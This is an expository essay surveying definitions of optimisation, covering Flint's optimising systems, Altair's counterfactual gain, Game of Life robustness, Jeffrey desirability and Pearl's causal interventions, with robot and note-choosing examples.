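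A system's robustness is how many dimensions we can disturb it along, and how far, without changing where it tends to end up. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Flipping one bit in the robot's memory might disable it, whereas few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

Flint adds two more measures. Duality is how far we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part that it optimises. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic. A tree isn't, although it grows towards its full size from a seed or even from a stump. Its DNA may look like the part that does the optimising, but every cell has a copy, and the DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell.

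Retargetability is the extent to which a microscopic change can give a system a new target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it push the ball to the highest point in the valley, but no comparable change would make the ball roll there by itself. To make a tree grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once. A reader of the essay observed that a system is easier to retarget through its sensors than through the parts that act. A thermostat will heat a house to a higher temperature if someone turns up the dial or makes the thermometer read too low.

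### What swapping the notes reveals

We can apply Flint's test to the left-turning robot and the note-reading robot. Let the target set contain the states in which the robot holds the $10, and let the starting states be the two layouts of the notes. The note-reading robot reaches the target from both layouts, but the left-turning robot reaches it from only one. If we swapped the notes after the robot had set off, a robot that keeps checking its camera would turn round, while one that reads the notes only once, at the door, would take the $5.

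The observer has to supply the target. If the target is for the robot to end up with the left-hand note, the left-turning robot reaches it from both layouts, while the note-reading robot reaches it from only one. The two robots are therefore optimising systems for different targets.

The $10 note stays on the left, so the test relies on a run that never occurs. But the observer doesn't have to decide what would replace the robot, as they would with a default distribution, because the robot stays in the room. The rule T, which takes each state to the next, determines the outcome for the swapped layout just as it does for the real one. Given T, a target and a set of starting states, the observer can work out which of those states lead to the target.

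### Altair's gain over the average

Altair, who leads Dovetail, has proposed a numerical version for deterministic systems in an unfinished draft. It starts with a ranking of states from worst to best and a weight for each state. As in Yudkowsky's measure, the score Ω(x) is minus the logarithm of the total weight of the states at least as good as x. If x leads to the state fᵗ(x) after t steps, the gain along that trajectory is

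Ω(fᵗ(x)) − Ω(x).

Altair then chooses a set X of starting states and averages the gain over all of them. A trajectory's counterfactual optimisation is its own gain minus this average. Some systems drift up the ranking whatever happens, and subtracting the average keeps that drift from counting as optimisation.

The result depends heavily on X. Suppose we rank the states of the room by how much money the robot holds, and give $0, $5 and $10 equal weight. Each robot starts at 0 bits and finishes at 1.58 bits. The counterfactual optimisation of each robot is as follows.

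| Starting states in X | Note-reading robot | Left-turning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Both layouts, with the same robot | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| The actual layout, once with the working robot and once with a broken one that never moves | 0.79 bits | 0.79 bits |

If X contains both layouts, the note-reading robot gets no credit because it does equally well in each. The left-turning robot scores higher because the actual layout happens to suit it. If X contains a broken robot instead, both robots get the same credit. The number measures how unusual the trajectory is within X, and success is not unusual for a robot that succeeds from everywhere in X. Altair suggests that X could be all possible starting states or a statistical sample of them. Either way, someone has to choose what to compare the trajectory with, much as they have to choose a default distribution.

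### Looking for an optimiser in the Game of Life

Altair treats robustness separately, as how much of the starting state we can change before the gain disappears. His example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and a glider gun is a larger pattern that keeps producing gliders.

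Altair imagines a gun on an otherwise empty board and ranks states by the number of gliders they contain. For each cell in turn, he would flip that cell, run the board for 1,000 generations and count the gliders. He expects most flips either to make no difference or to leave almost no gliders. He doesn't report this calculation in the draft, but says in a note that he would love to run it.

Altair would use the same method to locate an optimiser. If changing certain cells destroys the gain, he thinks it reasonable to say the optimiser is in those cells. Some optimisers would have no particular location. Life would grow back over any square mile of the Earth cleared of it, so no single square mile contains the optimiser. The method can also pick out the wrong cells. Someone might change blank cells far from the gun into a pattern that flies across the board and destroys the gun. Altair wouldn't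 count those cells as part of the optimiser, and he hopes that changing one cell at a time would avoid most such cases.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. On Altair's test, the liver would seem to be part of such an optimiser, because removing it stops the earning. Flint thinks the question has no answer. The person and the economy together form an optimising system, and asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver is an optimiser for its own work in the body, but not for income.

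Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, define robustness exactly. They represent an agent as a pattern p with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings as another pattern c, which they call a context. Instantiation puts p into c by replacing the part of c that p will occupy, which by default includes a border one cell wide, producing a complete board, c(p). Let C be a set of contexts and P a set of boards. Then p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the board c(p) eventually reaches P. The question of what the same agent would do in other surroundings has a definite answer, because anyone can put p into another context and run the board.

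The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P. We can also fix the contexts and look for the smallest P that p always reaches. Krakovna and Kumar relate this P to the goal a system appears to have, judging by its behaviour in those contexts.

The main example is the eater, a pattern that can absorb a glider and return to its original shape. If gliders approach along the right path, the board ends up empty apart from the eater, much as the ball ends up at the bottom of the valley. A block, which is a square of four live cells, is less robust. It recovers if one of its cells is deleted, because the gap has exactly three live neighbours and so the cell comes back at the next step. But a live cell placed next to the block can destroy it. A commenter said it was still an open problem whether a pattern exists that can recover from every possible single-cell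 change.

Instantiation also allows disturbances to come from inside the world. Instead of intervening from outside at step 500, Krakovna and Kumar can choose a context with a glider that will hit the agent then. One of them conceded that there are probably outside interventions that no context can reproduce.

They suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. A pattern that works as a computer is highly retargetable because changing its input can make it produce many different results. For the same reason, a stray glider that altered the input would make it produce the wrong result.

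Krakovna and Kumar originally counted the empty board as an optimising system, since a few stray cells on it soon die out. They dropped the example when they realised that stray cells also die out in the empty space around any other finite pattern, which would make every finite pattern an optimising system. A commenter was willing to accept this result, arguing that if two planets 20 light years away are about to collide, the universe as a whole is an optimising system for that collision, because it will happen whatever people on Earth do. The commenter suggested splitting such a universe into causally independent parts and studying each separately.

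### Bottle caps, black holes and one-step solutions

Filan also proposed the bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions of optimisation. Flint argues that a capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, because the target set (the configurations with all the water inside) is no smaller than the basin, and because a water molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in.

A reader of the essay objected that the first reason depends on where we draw the basin. If we also include the states with some water outside, a bottle with an ordinary cap still isn't an optimising system, because the water doesn't return. But a cap that only let molecules in would gradually collect all the water in a sealed room, which would make the bottle an optimising system. The second law of thermodynamics rules out such a cap unless it has a power source. Another reader thought that the target shouldn't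 have to be smaller than the basin. For example, a highly capable AI might aim only to keep a chess set in a certain position, with no preference about what happens once someone disturbs the pieces. Its target and basin would coincide, although it might fend off all sorts of threats.

Simple attractors raise the opposite worry, that the definition includes too much. A metal bar tends towards an even temperature from almost any pattern of hot and cold. Flint agreed that a galaxy whose large black hole pulls in the matter around it would qualify as an optimising system, and added that he had not yet found a good definition of agency. *Defining optimization* also accepts attractors as optimisers and calls the more interesting ones "agents". Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* likewise treats optimisation as a weaker notion than agency, and he wants to understand optimisation first.

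The reviewer who called the perturbation clause redundant thought learning was missing. On this view, an agent can steer many different universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A ball is not an agent because it reaches the bottom only in valleys of the right shape. The reviewer warned that ignoring learning puts the dangers of AI in the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, though they need very different solutions.

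The definition may also leave out real optimisers. One commenter described a program that finds the minimum of a function by algebra. To minimise (x − 3)², it calculates the slope, 2(x − 3), sets this to zero and returns 3. The program doesn't start with an estimate and improve it, so if someone overwrites the answer with 7, it stays at 7. The commenter argued that an optimisation problem has no built-in notion of time, so it would be surprising if every optimiser had to approach its target gradually. The program would also return the right answer for many other functions, but this doesn't make it fit the definition, because changing the function changes the target.

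### When the laws never merge two histories

Under the second law of thermodynamics, a closed system tends towards maximum entropy, which for matter in a sealed chamber usually means evenly spread gas. Maximum entropy therefore looks like a target with an enormous basin. Flint replies that nearly all possible states of the universe are already close to maximum entropy, so the target would fill almost the whole basin and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system. A reader drew the opposite conclusion, that a system which gets nearly everything into its target set is a strong optimiser. They disagree about whether a system's strength as an optimiser depends on how reliably it reaches the target or on how small the target is.

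Entropy also means that no optimising system lasts forever. The builders' chamber will eventually run out of power, and the house will decay. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only what happens up to some time T.

Reversible laws pose a deeper difficulty, because under them two different states never lead to the same later state. In the Game of Life, histories can merge. For example, a whole block and a block with one cell missing are both followed by a whole block. Under reversible laws, 1,000 different starting states of the chamber must lead to 1,000 different final states. These can all contain the same house, but they must differ in some other way, such as the motion of the air. A large basin can therefore shrink to a small target only if we describe the target by just part of the system.

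Daniel C and Aram Ebtekar (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, ask how an agent can produce this convergence without reducing the entropy of the whole. They divide the universe into the agent, the subsystem it is optimising and the rest of the environment. One possibility they describe is that the agent releases waste heat into the environment as it works. This fits the builders, whose work warms the air while the bricks become more orderly. Their account also brings back the division between optimiser and surroundings that Flint wanted to avoid.

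### How small is a small target?

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but we can change their relative sizes without changing the system's interesting behaviour. A commenter proposed adding dummy dimensions that the laws always reset to zero. Suppose the robot's room has 20 lamps that all go out at the first step, however we set them. The two starting layouts become 2 × 2²⁰, or 2,097,152, starting states, while the number of final states stays the same. By this count the system optimises about a million times better, although the robot behaves exactly as before.

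The commenter suggested choosing the simplest adequate configuration space, but noted that people with different ideas of simplicity might still disagree. Leaving out the lamps seems obvious only because we already think the robot and the notes are what matter.

When a quantity varies continuously, both sets may contain infinitely many states, so we need a measure of size other than a count, such as length. The estimates between 1.41 and 1.42 make up 1/900 of the range from 1 to 10 on an ordinary scale, but about 1/326 of it on a logarithmic scale. Neither scale is the correct one for the program. Krakovna and Kumar faced the same problem with sets of boards. They considered counting the boards, counting live cells, drawing the smallest rectangle around the live cells, and using the length of the shortest program that describes the set. They found no clearly correct choice and left the measure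 of size unspecified.

Some goals, such as making money or travelling as fast as possible, have no target set, because more is always better. Several readers suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states. Flint worried that every system would then be an optimising system, because we can always find some ranking that its trajectory climbs. Altair admits in *Draft introduction to optimization* that his framework has this problem. In *Draft inferring minimizers*, he explores a possible solution using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A ranking made up to fit one trajectory would then fail for the same reason as the ordering invented to fit the coin flips.

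### Which disturbances count

A satellite loses speed to the thin air around it, and without a correction it will eventually fall to Earth. A reader of Flint's essay used this example to show that whether something is an optimising system depends on what we count as a disturbance. If the drag is part of the system and the target is scorched wreckage on the ground, the satellite is an optimising system, and a rocket that keeps it in orbit is a disturbance. We can also describe the same motion with the rocket as part of the system and the orbit as the target, which makes the drag the disturbance.

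Physical size is a poor guide to which disturbances should count, even though counting only small ones might seem natural. Flicking a switch can turn off a powerful AI system that might cope with an earthquake. Another commenter argued that we can't measure the size of disturbances in an interesting way without already knowing which parts of the system are doing the optimising. Flint's definition was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Demski made much the same complaint as the commenter, but about default distributions.

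Altair's draft suggests weighting disturbances by how likely they are. We care about robustness because we don't know everything about the state we are in, so he proposes putting a probability distribution over starting states and looking at how much optimisation results across it. This gives a cosmic ray striking the robot's memory less weight than a gust of wind. But in a deterministic world only one starting state is real, and the probabilities of the others reflect an observer's ignorance. Two observers who agree about every law and every event could therefore disagree about how robust the same robot is.

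## What the courses of events that never happen are

Yudkowsky's measure, Flint's definition and Altair's averages all refer to states that the system never reaches. Herrmann, Lopez-Wild, Demski and Kumar asked what these states are. Only the realised trajectory happens, and they argue that the others don't exist "in any deep sense". People use these other trajectories because someone, usually the person using them, thinks they are possible. The four came to this question while trying to connect Flint's optimising systems with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and philosophy.

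### Why a rock can count as a maximiser

According to expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs about how likely each outcome is. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, applies the idea to whole courses of events. An agent has a model of the world, a belief about the world's current state and a utility function on trajectories, and its best policy is the one with the highest expected utility. Agents are usually expected to fit this description because of "coherence theorems", such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

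But these theorems only show that an agent behaves as if it were maximising something, and an observer can fit such a description to any behaviour, just as one can invent an ordering to fit a series of coin flips. An observer can describe Herrmann and colleagues' rock as preferring above all to sit still, but also as preferring to roll if something bumps it. If the rock leapt into the air, the observer could add a preference for leaping, so the description doesn't predict what the rock will do.

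The theory does rule something out when there is an independent scale, such as money. Suppose someone pays $1 to exchange an apple for an orange, then $1 to exchange it back. They now have the fruit they started with and $2 less. According to the theory, this person is irrational, has no utility function over apples and oranges, or doesn't value having more money with the same fruit. These requirements are weak, but even they can't be applied to a rock, because a rock doesn't pay for anything.

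An agent with wildly false beliefs can maximise expected utility perfectly and still fail at everything it tries. Herrmann and colleagues therefore wanted to know when describing something as a maximiser should change what we expect to happen. Flint's definition looked promising because it excludes the rock. A rock stays wherever someone puts it, so it can end up anywhere it can start, and its target set is no smaller than the configuration space.

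### Probabilities for whole trajectories

The construction begins with the set Ω of all trajectories. If time moves in steps, each trajectory assigns a state in the configuration space C to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. An event is a set of trajectories. The simplest events have the form "at time t, the state is somewhere in B", where B is a region of C. Combining these gives more complicated events, such as "the lamp comes on at some point and stays on". A probability measure P gives each event a number from 0 to 1. P(Ω) is 1, and the probabilities of events that don't overlap add up.

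P assigns probabilities to trajectories and not directly to states because the probability that the robot is by the window, for example, depends on the time and on all the routes by which the robot could get there. The probability of a state at time t is the total probability of the trajectories that pass through it at t. Many trajectories in Ω are absurd, such as those in which the robot is at the door at one moment and on the ceiling at the next, and P can give these a probability of zero.

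When time is continuous, any event we can build from the simple ones depends on the state at no more than countably many moments, so the set of trajectories without sudden jumps is not one of these events. Herrmann and colleagues therefore include only continuous trajectories in Ω in this case.

Each trajectory also gets a utility. Sometimes this is a total over moments, as when the utility of a day's heating is the comfort of all its minutes added together. But an agent that turns left doesn't thereby select a single complete trajectory, because turning left leaves countless details open. It needs values for sets of trajectories, and Herrmann and colleagues take these from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey treats acts, outcomes and states of the world alike as propositions, and philosophers commonly identify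 a proposition with the set of possible worlds where it is true. Here the worlds are trajectories. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be mutually exclusive ways for p to be true that together cover every way. The desirability of p is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p.

Herrmann and colleagues wrote P(p | pᵢ) where the formula needs P(pᵢ | p), and a reader used a die to show the mistake. Let p be "the die shows an even number", and suppose a roll pays one dollar per spot. P(even | 2), P(even | 4) and P(even | 6) are all 1, so the reversed formula values an even roll at 2 + 4 + 6 = $12, although no roll can pay more than $6. The correct formula gives each of the three results a weight of 1/3, so an even roll is worth $4.

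Now suppose that Emmy might drop her money down a drain, and that P is as follows.

| What happens | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Emmy goes left and keeps the $10 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Emmy goes left and drops it | 0.2 | 0 |
| Emmy goes right and keeps the $5 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Emmy goes right and drops it | 0.05 | 0 |

The probability that she goes left is 0.8, so

Des(left) = 10 × 0.6/0.8 + 0 × 0.2/0.8 = 7.5.

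The probability that she goes right is 0.2, so

Des(right) = 5 × 0.15/0.2 + 0 × 0.05/0.2 = 3.75.

Going left is better. The result doesn't depend on how likely she is to go left in the first place. If that probability fell to 0.1 while her chance of keeping the money stayed at three in four on either side, the two values would still be 7.5 and 3.75. (An action with probability zero has no value at all, because the formula then divides by zero.)

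If Emmy goes left, the value of 3.75 for going right comes entirely from trajectories that never happen. Another observer might think she would probably drop the money on the right, and so swap the probabilities 0.15 and 0.05, which would make going right worth 1.25. Both observers give the same probabilities to what happens on the left, so watching Emmy go left and keep the $10 wouldn't favour either observer's probabilities over the other's. Jeffrey's formula calculates the values of actions from the probabilities of trajectories, but it takes those probabilities as given.

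### What an act is

Jeffrey's theory suits an embedded agent in one respect, because it treats an act as one more fact about the world. The earlier theory of the economist and statistician Leonard Savage separates acts, states and outcomes. It defines an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and it requires the agent to have preferences over all such functions, including some that make no sense, such as an act whose outcome in cold weather is "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". Jeffrey's agents rank only propositions that they consider possible.

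The drawback is that the formula does not distinguish what the agent does from what merely happens. Emmy's dropping the money has a desirability of 0, which we calculate in the same way as the desirability of going left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Jeffrey's agent to someone who assesses their own options from a third-person perspective. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) explains how this perspective may leave out the difference between predicting and deciding. A player who predicts that they will lose a game relies on evidence, such as the opponent's skill, while a player who decides to lose relies on whatever they think counts in favour of losing. In Emmy's case, the 0.8 is a prediction about what she will do, and the comparison of 7.5 with 3.75 bears on what to do. Someone still has to specify which propositions she can make true.

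Herrmann and colleagues consider three ways of adding this:

- **Choosing among sets of trajectories.** At certain moments, the agent makes one of several mutually exclusive events true. Emmy picks between the two trajectories in the table where she goes left and the two where she goes right. This fits Jeffrey's theory most easily, but it stipulates that she can choose and doesn't explain how.
- **Choosing the dynamics.** The agent picks the rule by which states follow one another, either once at the outset or repeatedly along the way. Emmy would choose between a rule that takes her left and a rule that takes her right. To include this in Jeffrey's theory, we have to add events such as "the first rule holds" to those that have probabilities.
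- **Being a certain shape of agent from the start.** The agent and its surroundings together make up the state, and the laws do the rest. Having a note-reading robot in the room restricts the possible starting states to those that contain such a robot. No choice interrupts the dynamics at any later moment.

The last reading describes an embedded agent most directly, though Herrmann and colleagues find it the least natural in Jeffrey's theory. A reader suggested connecting it with the first reading by treating the agent's later action as a fact about the trajectory that has no consequences until the agent acts. Another possibility was to build in a rule that leads from information to an action. These suggestions aren't equivalent, because with $10 on the left, the left-turning robot and the note-reading robot have the same action built in but different rules. Herrmann and colleagues liked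 the idea and hoped to find conditions under which the different readings lead to the same choices.

They ultimately wanted to prove that expected utility maximisers are robust optimisers. They thought the theorem would more likely be that the whole system becomes a more robust optimiser as the set of acts available to such an agent grows. On the last reading, it would be that the system is more robust the more closely the agent's shape resembles that of a maximiser. They also wondered whether maximisers take shorter routes to their targets, as a robot hand might solve a Rubik's cube in the fewest turns. They did not prove any of this, and proposed settling on one notion of an act before trying.

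A proof would need some assumption about the agent's beliefs. Adding acts can never lower the highest desirability available, because the agent can still choose the old best act, but it can make the agent actually do worse. Suppose a robot that can only turn left takes the $10. An engineer then gives it the ability to turn right, but a fault in its camera makes it read the $5 note as a $20 note. It maximises expected utility, so it turns right and takes $5. The same four researchers had suggested in an earlier list of projects starting from the "grain of truth" condition, roughly that the agent initially gives the true hypothesis some probability.

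The agent would also need a lot of computing power, because in the classical picture it has to maximise over an exponentially large space of trajectories. *Math for AI safety* counts this as a serious drawback. Even the door and the lamp have about 10⁶⁰ trajectories over a hundred moments.

### Possibility as someone's uncertainty

Herrmann and Lopez-Wild think that possibility is always epistemic, so something is possible only in the sense that some agent's knowledge doesn't rule it out. On this view, the configuration space contains the states an agent thinks possible, the trajectories are the histories it envisions, and the target set is a goal it has chosen. The whole dynamical system is part of a model of the world rather than part of the world itself. A tree that grew before anyone existed to observe it is then an optimising system relative to our model of it, and there is no further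 question of whether it was one independently of any model.

This view makes it easier to say how small a target is. If size means probability, adding 20 lamps that always go out does not change how well optimised the robot's room looks. The lamps split each starting layout into about a million versions, but the probabilities of these versions add up to the layout's original probability. An observer who never thought the lamps relevant also has no reason to include them.

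The more an observer knows, the fewer alternatives they can imagine. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, an essay on optimisation and counterfactuals, asks what would have been different if there had been no storm in Texas today. An ancient Greek can imagine that Zeus was less angry. A weather expert who saw the storm coming three days ago has to imagine different weather in the neighbouring states as well. A superintelligence can find no way for the storm not to have happened.

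Subjective probabilities still have to fit together. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the view that a probability is a degree of belief and may differ from agent to agent. It also cites a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Under Cox's conditions, anyone who represents degrees of plausibility with real numbers must reason with them by the rules of ordinary probability theory. An observer who gave Emmy an 80% chance of going left and a 30% chance of going right would break these rules, but the observer who swapped 0.15 and 0.05 would not.

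An observer also couldn't always recover Emmy's probabilities from her choices. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented as maximising Jeffrey's desirability. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two probability functions can fit the same preferences and disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable. Economists who rely only on what choices reveal regard this as a serious problem. The philosopher James Joyce thinks we should expect it, because reasonable preferences shouldn't be enough to determine a person's beliefs.

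### Possibility grounded in the world

The philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds exist just as ours does, so every possible trajectory happens somewhere. Few philosophers accept this. Even if it were true, it wouldn't help Emmy much. Someone like her goes right in many of those worlds, and she would still need to know which of them is relevant to her choice.

Others try to ground counterfactuals in something in our own world. *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, argues that counterfactuals are made up but causality is real. The laws of physics work almost equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they don't by themselves suggest that earlier states produce later ones. But the universe began in a highly ordered, low-entropy state and has become more disordered since. If the final state had come first and produced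 the earlier ones, it would have had to be one of the extremely rare final states that lead back to an ordered beginning. Tailcalled concludes that it is far more plausible that the universe began in a simple state and developed forwards. On this view, we make a counterfactual by altering a causal system on paper and working out the consequences.

Some readers were not persuaded, and one pointed out that the ordered beginning itself needs explaining. Someone else in the wider debate argued that causation is also a feature of our models, because we only ever observe one thing following another.

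Philosophers also disagree about whether laws of nature are more basic than counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have used counterfactuals to analyse causation, explanation and freedom, among other things. Marc Lange explains laws partly in terms of counterfactuals, whereas Tim Maudlin explains counterfactuals in terms of laws. If Lange is right, we can't use laws to give an independent account of what would have happened.

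Even if laws come first, they settle only part of the dispute. The rule T determines whether a robot reaches the $10 from a particular layout, regardless of who is observing. But how robustly the robot does so still depends on which layouts someone includes and how much weight they give each one.

Complexity might supply the weights. Universal induction weights a hypothesis by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. K depends on the programming language, but switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the programs are. A 10-bit change matters little for a description of a million bits, but it can change the weight of a simple hypothesis by a factor of 1,024. Simplicity doesn't rule out the rock as an optimiser either, because "stay where you are" is about as simple as a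 goal can be.

### When the observer expects success

If a small target is an improbable one, Baker's objection returns: the target stops being small once the observer knows about the optimiser. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the room contains a note-reading robot, which is sure to get the $10. Any other machine gets it with probability 1/3. The overall probability that the machine gets the $10 is

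0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4.

When the observer sees the note-reading robot, the probability rises to 1. The target is now as large as it could be, although the robot has not changed.

One of the researchers was inclined to use the probability given that no optimiser is present, which is 1/3. The observer in the example has this number because they considered the optimiser's presence only one possibility. Someone who was always certain that the optimiser was there would give its absence a probability of zero, so they would have to construct a default. The researcher also admitted that the proposal doesn't yield a definition. Once we assume there is an optimising system, the target is no longer improbable, so by the same standard the system no longer counts as optimising.

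*Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises a similar case when it asks whether an asteroid optimises for a collision that astronomers can predict years ahead. One reply from readers relied on a prior distribution from before the outcome was known. Another was that the asteroid does optimise, because the collision wouldn't have happened without it, but by that standard nearly every cause would be an optimiser.

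A reader of Herrmann and colleagues' post proposed measuring the observer's remaining uncertainty about the final state by its entropy. On this measure, the more powerful the optimiser, the less the observer learns from seeing where the system ends up. With a finite list of states, this works without measuring the size of the target, but it again counts the rock as a powerful optimiser, since an observer who knows that the rock will stay put has no uncertainty left. The reply was that entropy brings back the problem of size when quantities vary continuously. If a robot is equally likely to stop anywhere along a one-metre line, the entropy of its position is log₂ 1 = 0 bits measured in metres, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits in centimetres, and about −10 bits in kilometres. Relative entropy doesn't depend on the units, but it requires a reference distribution, which also has to be chosen.

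Probabilities on trajectories partly solve this problem, because they can differ from one time to another. An observer who knows all about the note-reading robot gives it a probability of 0 of holding the $10 when it comes through the door, and a probability of 1 at the end. The target is small under the first probabilities and large under the second, even though the observer takes the robot into account. This test also excludes the rock, which has the same probability of being in its place at both times. However, a stone that someone has just dropped passes the test for the target "on the ground", and a robot that successfully guards a vase fails it, because the vase is safe at the start.

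### Leong's circle

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong argues that counterfactuals make sense only to someone who already uses them. Like Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, he takes them to be part of the map. People make maps for a purpose, so he asks why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as expecting the world to explode if he publishes his essay. The obvious answer is that an agent who reasoned like that would do badly. But to judge that, we have to compare how agents with different ideas of what is possible would fare in various possible worlds, which means we must already have decided which worlds are possible.

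Suppose Emmy believes that turning right would destroy the world. To check whether this belief is sensible, she compares agents who share it with agents who don't. In the worlds she considers possible, agents without the belief sometimes turn right and destroy everything, so the agents who share it do better. Someone with ordinary beliefs makes the same comparison and finds that Emmy misses out on money whenever the better note is on the right. Each of them therefore concludes that their own way of judging what is possible is better.

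Leong doesn't think this circularity is fatal. He argues that circular justification may be no worse than a chain of reasons that ends in an unjustified claim. He also wants his starting assumptions to be open to revision by evidence, just as Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to revise claims about space and time that Kant thought we knew before any experience. This helps with beliefs that Emmy's experience can contradict, but if she never turns right, she won't see that turning right leaves the world intact.

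He also admits that he struggled to turn this insight into a concrete theory of counterfactuals. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (July 2022), he adds that we can judge ways of handling a circular argument only from within some framework, so those judgements are circular too.

In January 2022 Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea, and tailcalled's essay won. In it, tailcalled tries to replace imagined comparisons with real ones. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and some leave more descendants than others. So instead of saying that organisms would do better if they reasoned about causes, we can say that organisms that reasoned about causes became more common. tailcalled still finds the causal version more enlightening, but concedes that it may bring back some circularity. We can observe which organisms multiplied, but to credit their reasoning,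 rather than luck or some other trait, is to claim that they would have done worse without it.

The essay also sketches a proof about a designer who chooses a program. The proof assumes that the program affects the world only through its outputs, that computing power is unlimited, and that the designer cares only about consequences. Under these assumptions, the best program follows causal decision theory, choosing the actions that would cause the best results. So a designer who accepts counterfactuals about which program to run has reason to build a program that reasons with many more. But the designer needs some counterfactuals to begin with, and tailcalled grants that none of the three assumptions is realistic. A reader objected more generally that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory.

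Other critics doubted that the circle is specific to counterfactuals. One argued that any belief leads to a circle if we keep asking for its justification. Leong replied that counterfactuals are harder to avoid than most concepts, because we need them even to talk about testing a theory with an experiment that nobody runs. A reader of tailcalled's essay suspected that the trouble comes from self-reference, since the usual examples concern the agent's own behaviour. An engineer doesn't have to predict her own conclusion to work out what would happen if a battery were always fully charged. Emmy can't avoid this when she considers her right turn, because the reasoning that decides whether she turns is part of the world she is reasoning about.

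## Drawing a boundary around the agent and intervening on it

If Emmy has no reason to turn right, supposing that she turns right anyway seems to mean supposing that something else is different too. Causal models let us change an action while leaving everything before it unchanged. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model predicts the effects of interventions and entails the truth value, or the probability, of counterfactual claims.

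The note-reading robot's room needs three variables. N is the side where the $10 note lies, A is the side to which the robot turns, and M is the money it ends up with. The equations are

A = N,

M = $10 if A = N, and $5 otherwise.

N has no equation, because whoever laid out the notes is not part of the model. We can draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from N to A because the robot reads the notes, and arrows from N and A to M because the money depends on both.

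An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who laid the foundations of this approach, writes do(A = right) for the intervention that makes the robot turn right. To apply it, we replace the equation A = N with A = right and keep the equation for M. If the $10 is on the left, M is then $5. We no longer have to decide whether a right turn would mean faulty circuits or swapped notes, because the notes stay where they are and the model contains no reason for the turn.

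The outside influence doesn't have to be a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action. A gust of wind that spun the robot round would count as an intervention, provided it didn't also move the notes.

### Setting an action and learning of it

Intervening on an action differs from conditioning on it, which means updating on the news that the action happened. Suppose the $10 is on the left with probability 0.8. The expected amounts of money are then as follows.

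| Turn | If we learn that the robot made this turn | If we set this turn from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Left | $10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = $9 |
| Right | $10 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = $6 |

If we learn that the robot turned right, we can infer that the $10 was on the right. If we turn the robot ourselves, its direction is no longer evidence about the notes. Jeffrey's desirability uses conditioning, so it rates the two turns equally, which is no help to someone who has to fix the robot's direction before seeing the notes. Once we know that the $10 is on the left, conditioning on a right turn means dividing by zero, while do(A = right) still gives $5. (The two calculations can also recommend different actions, as in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice.)

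The left-turning robot has the equation A = left. Setting its turn from outside gives the same $9 and $6 as for the note-reading robot, because the intervention deletes the only equation in which the robots differ. To tell them apart, we have to intervene on the notes. Under do(N = right), the note-reading robot gets $10 and the left-turning robot gets $5. So the agent is asking about interventions on A, and the observer about interventions on N.

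### Pearl's three levels

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sets out Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. At the lowest level, association, we ask what one observation indicates about another. At the next, intervention, we ask what happens if we do something. At the highest, counterfactuals, we ask what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently, given what we saw. We can answer a question only with information from its own level or a higher one.

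*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that counterfactuals in this narrower sense require a fully specified causal model, including assumptions about the underlying mechanisms. A forecast for each intervention is not enough. Suppose that Emmy keeps her money three times in four whichever way she turns. In one model, her hands are slippery one time in four, and she then drops the money on either side. In another, each side has its own independent hazard. Both models give the same probabilities for do(left) and do(right). But if Emmy turns left and drops the $10, the slippery-hands model implies that she would also have dropped the $5 had she turned right, while the separate-hazards model gives her a three in four chance of keeping it.

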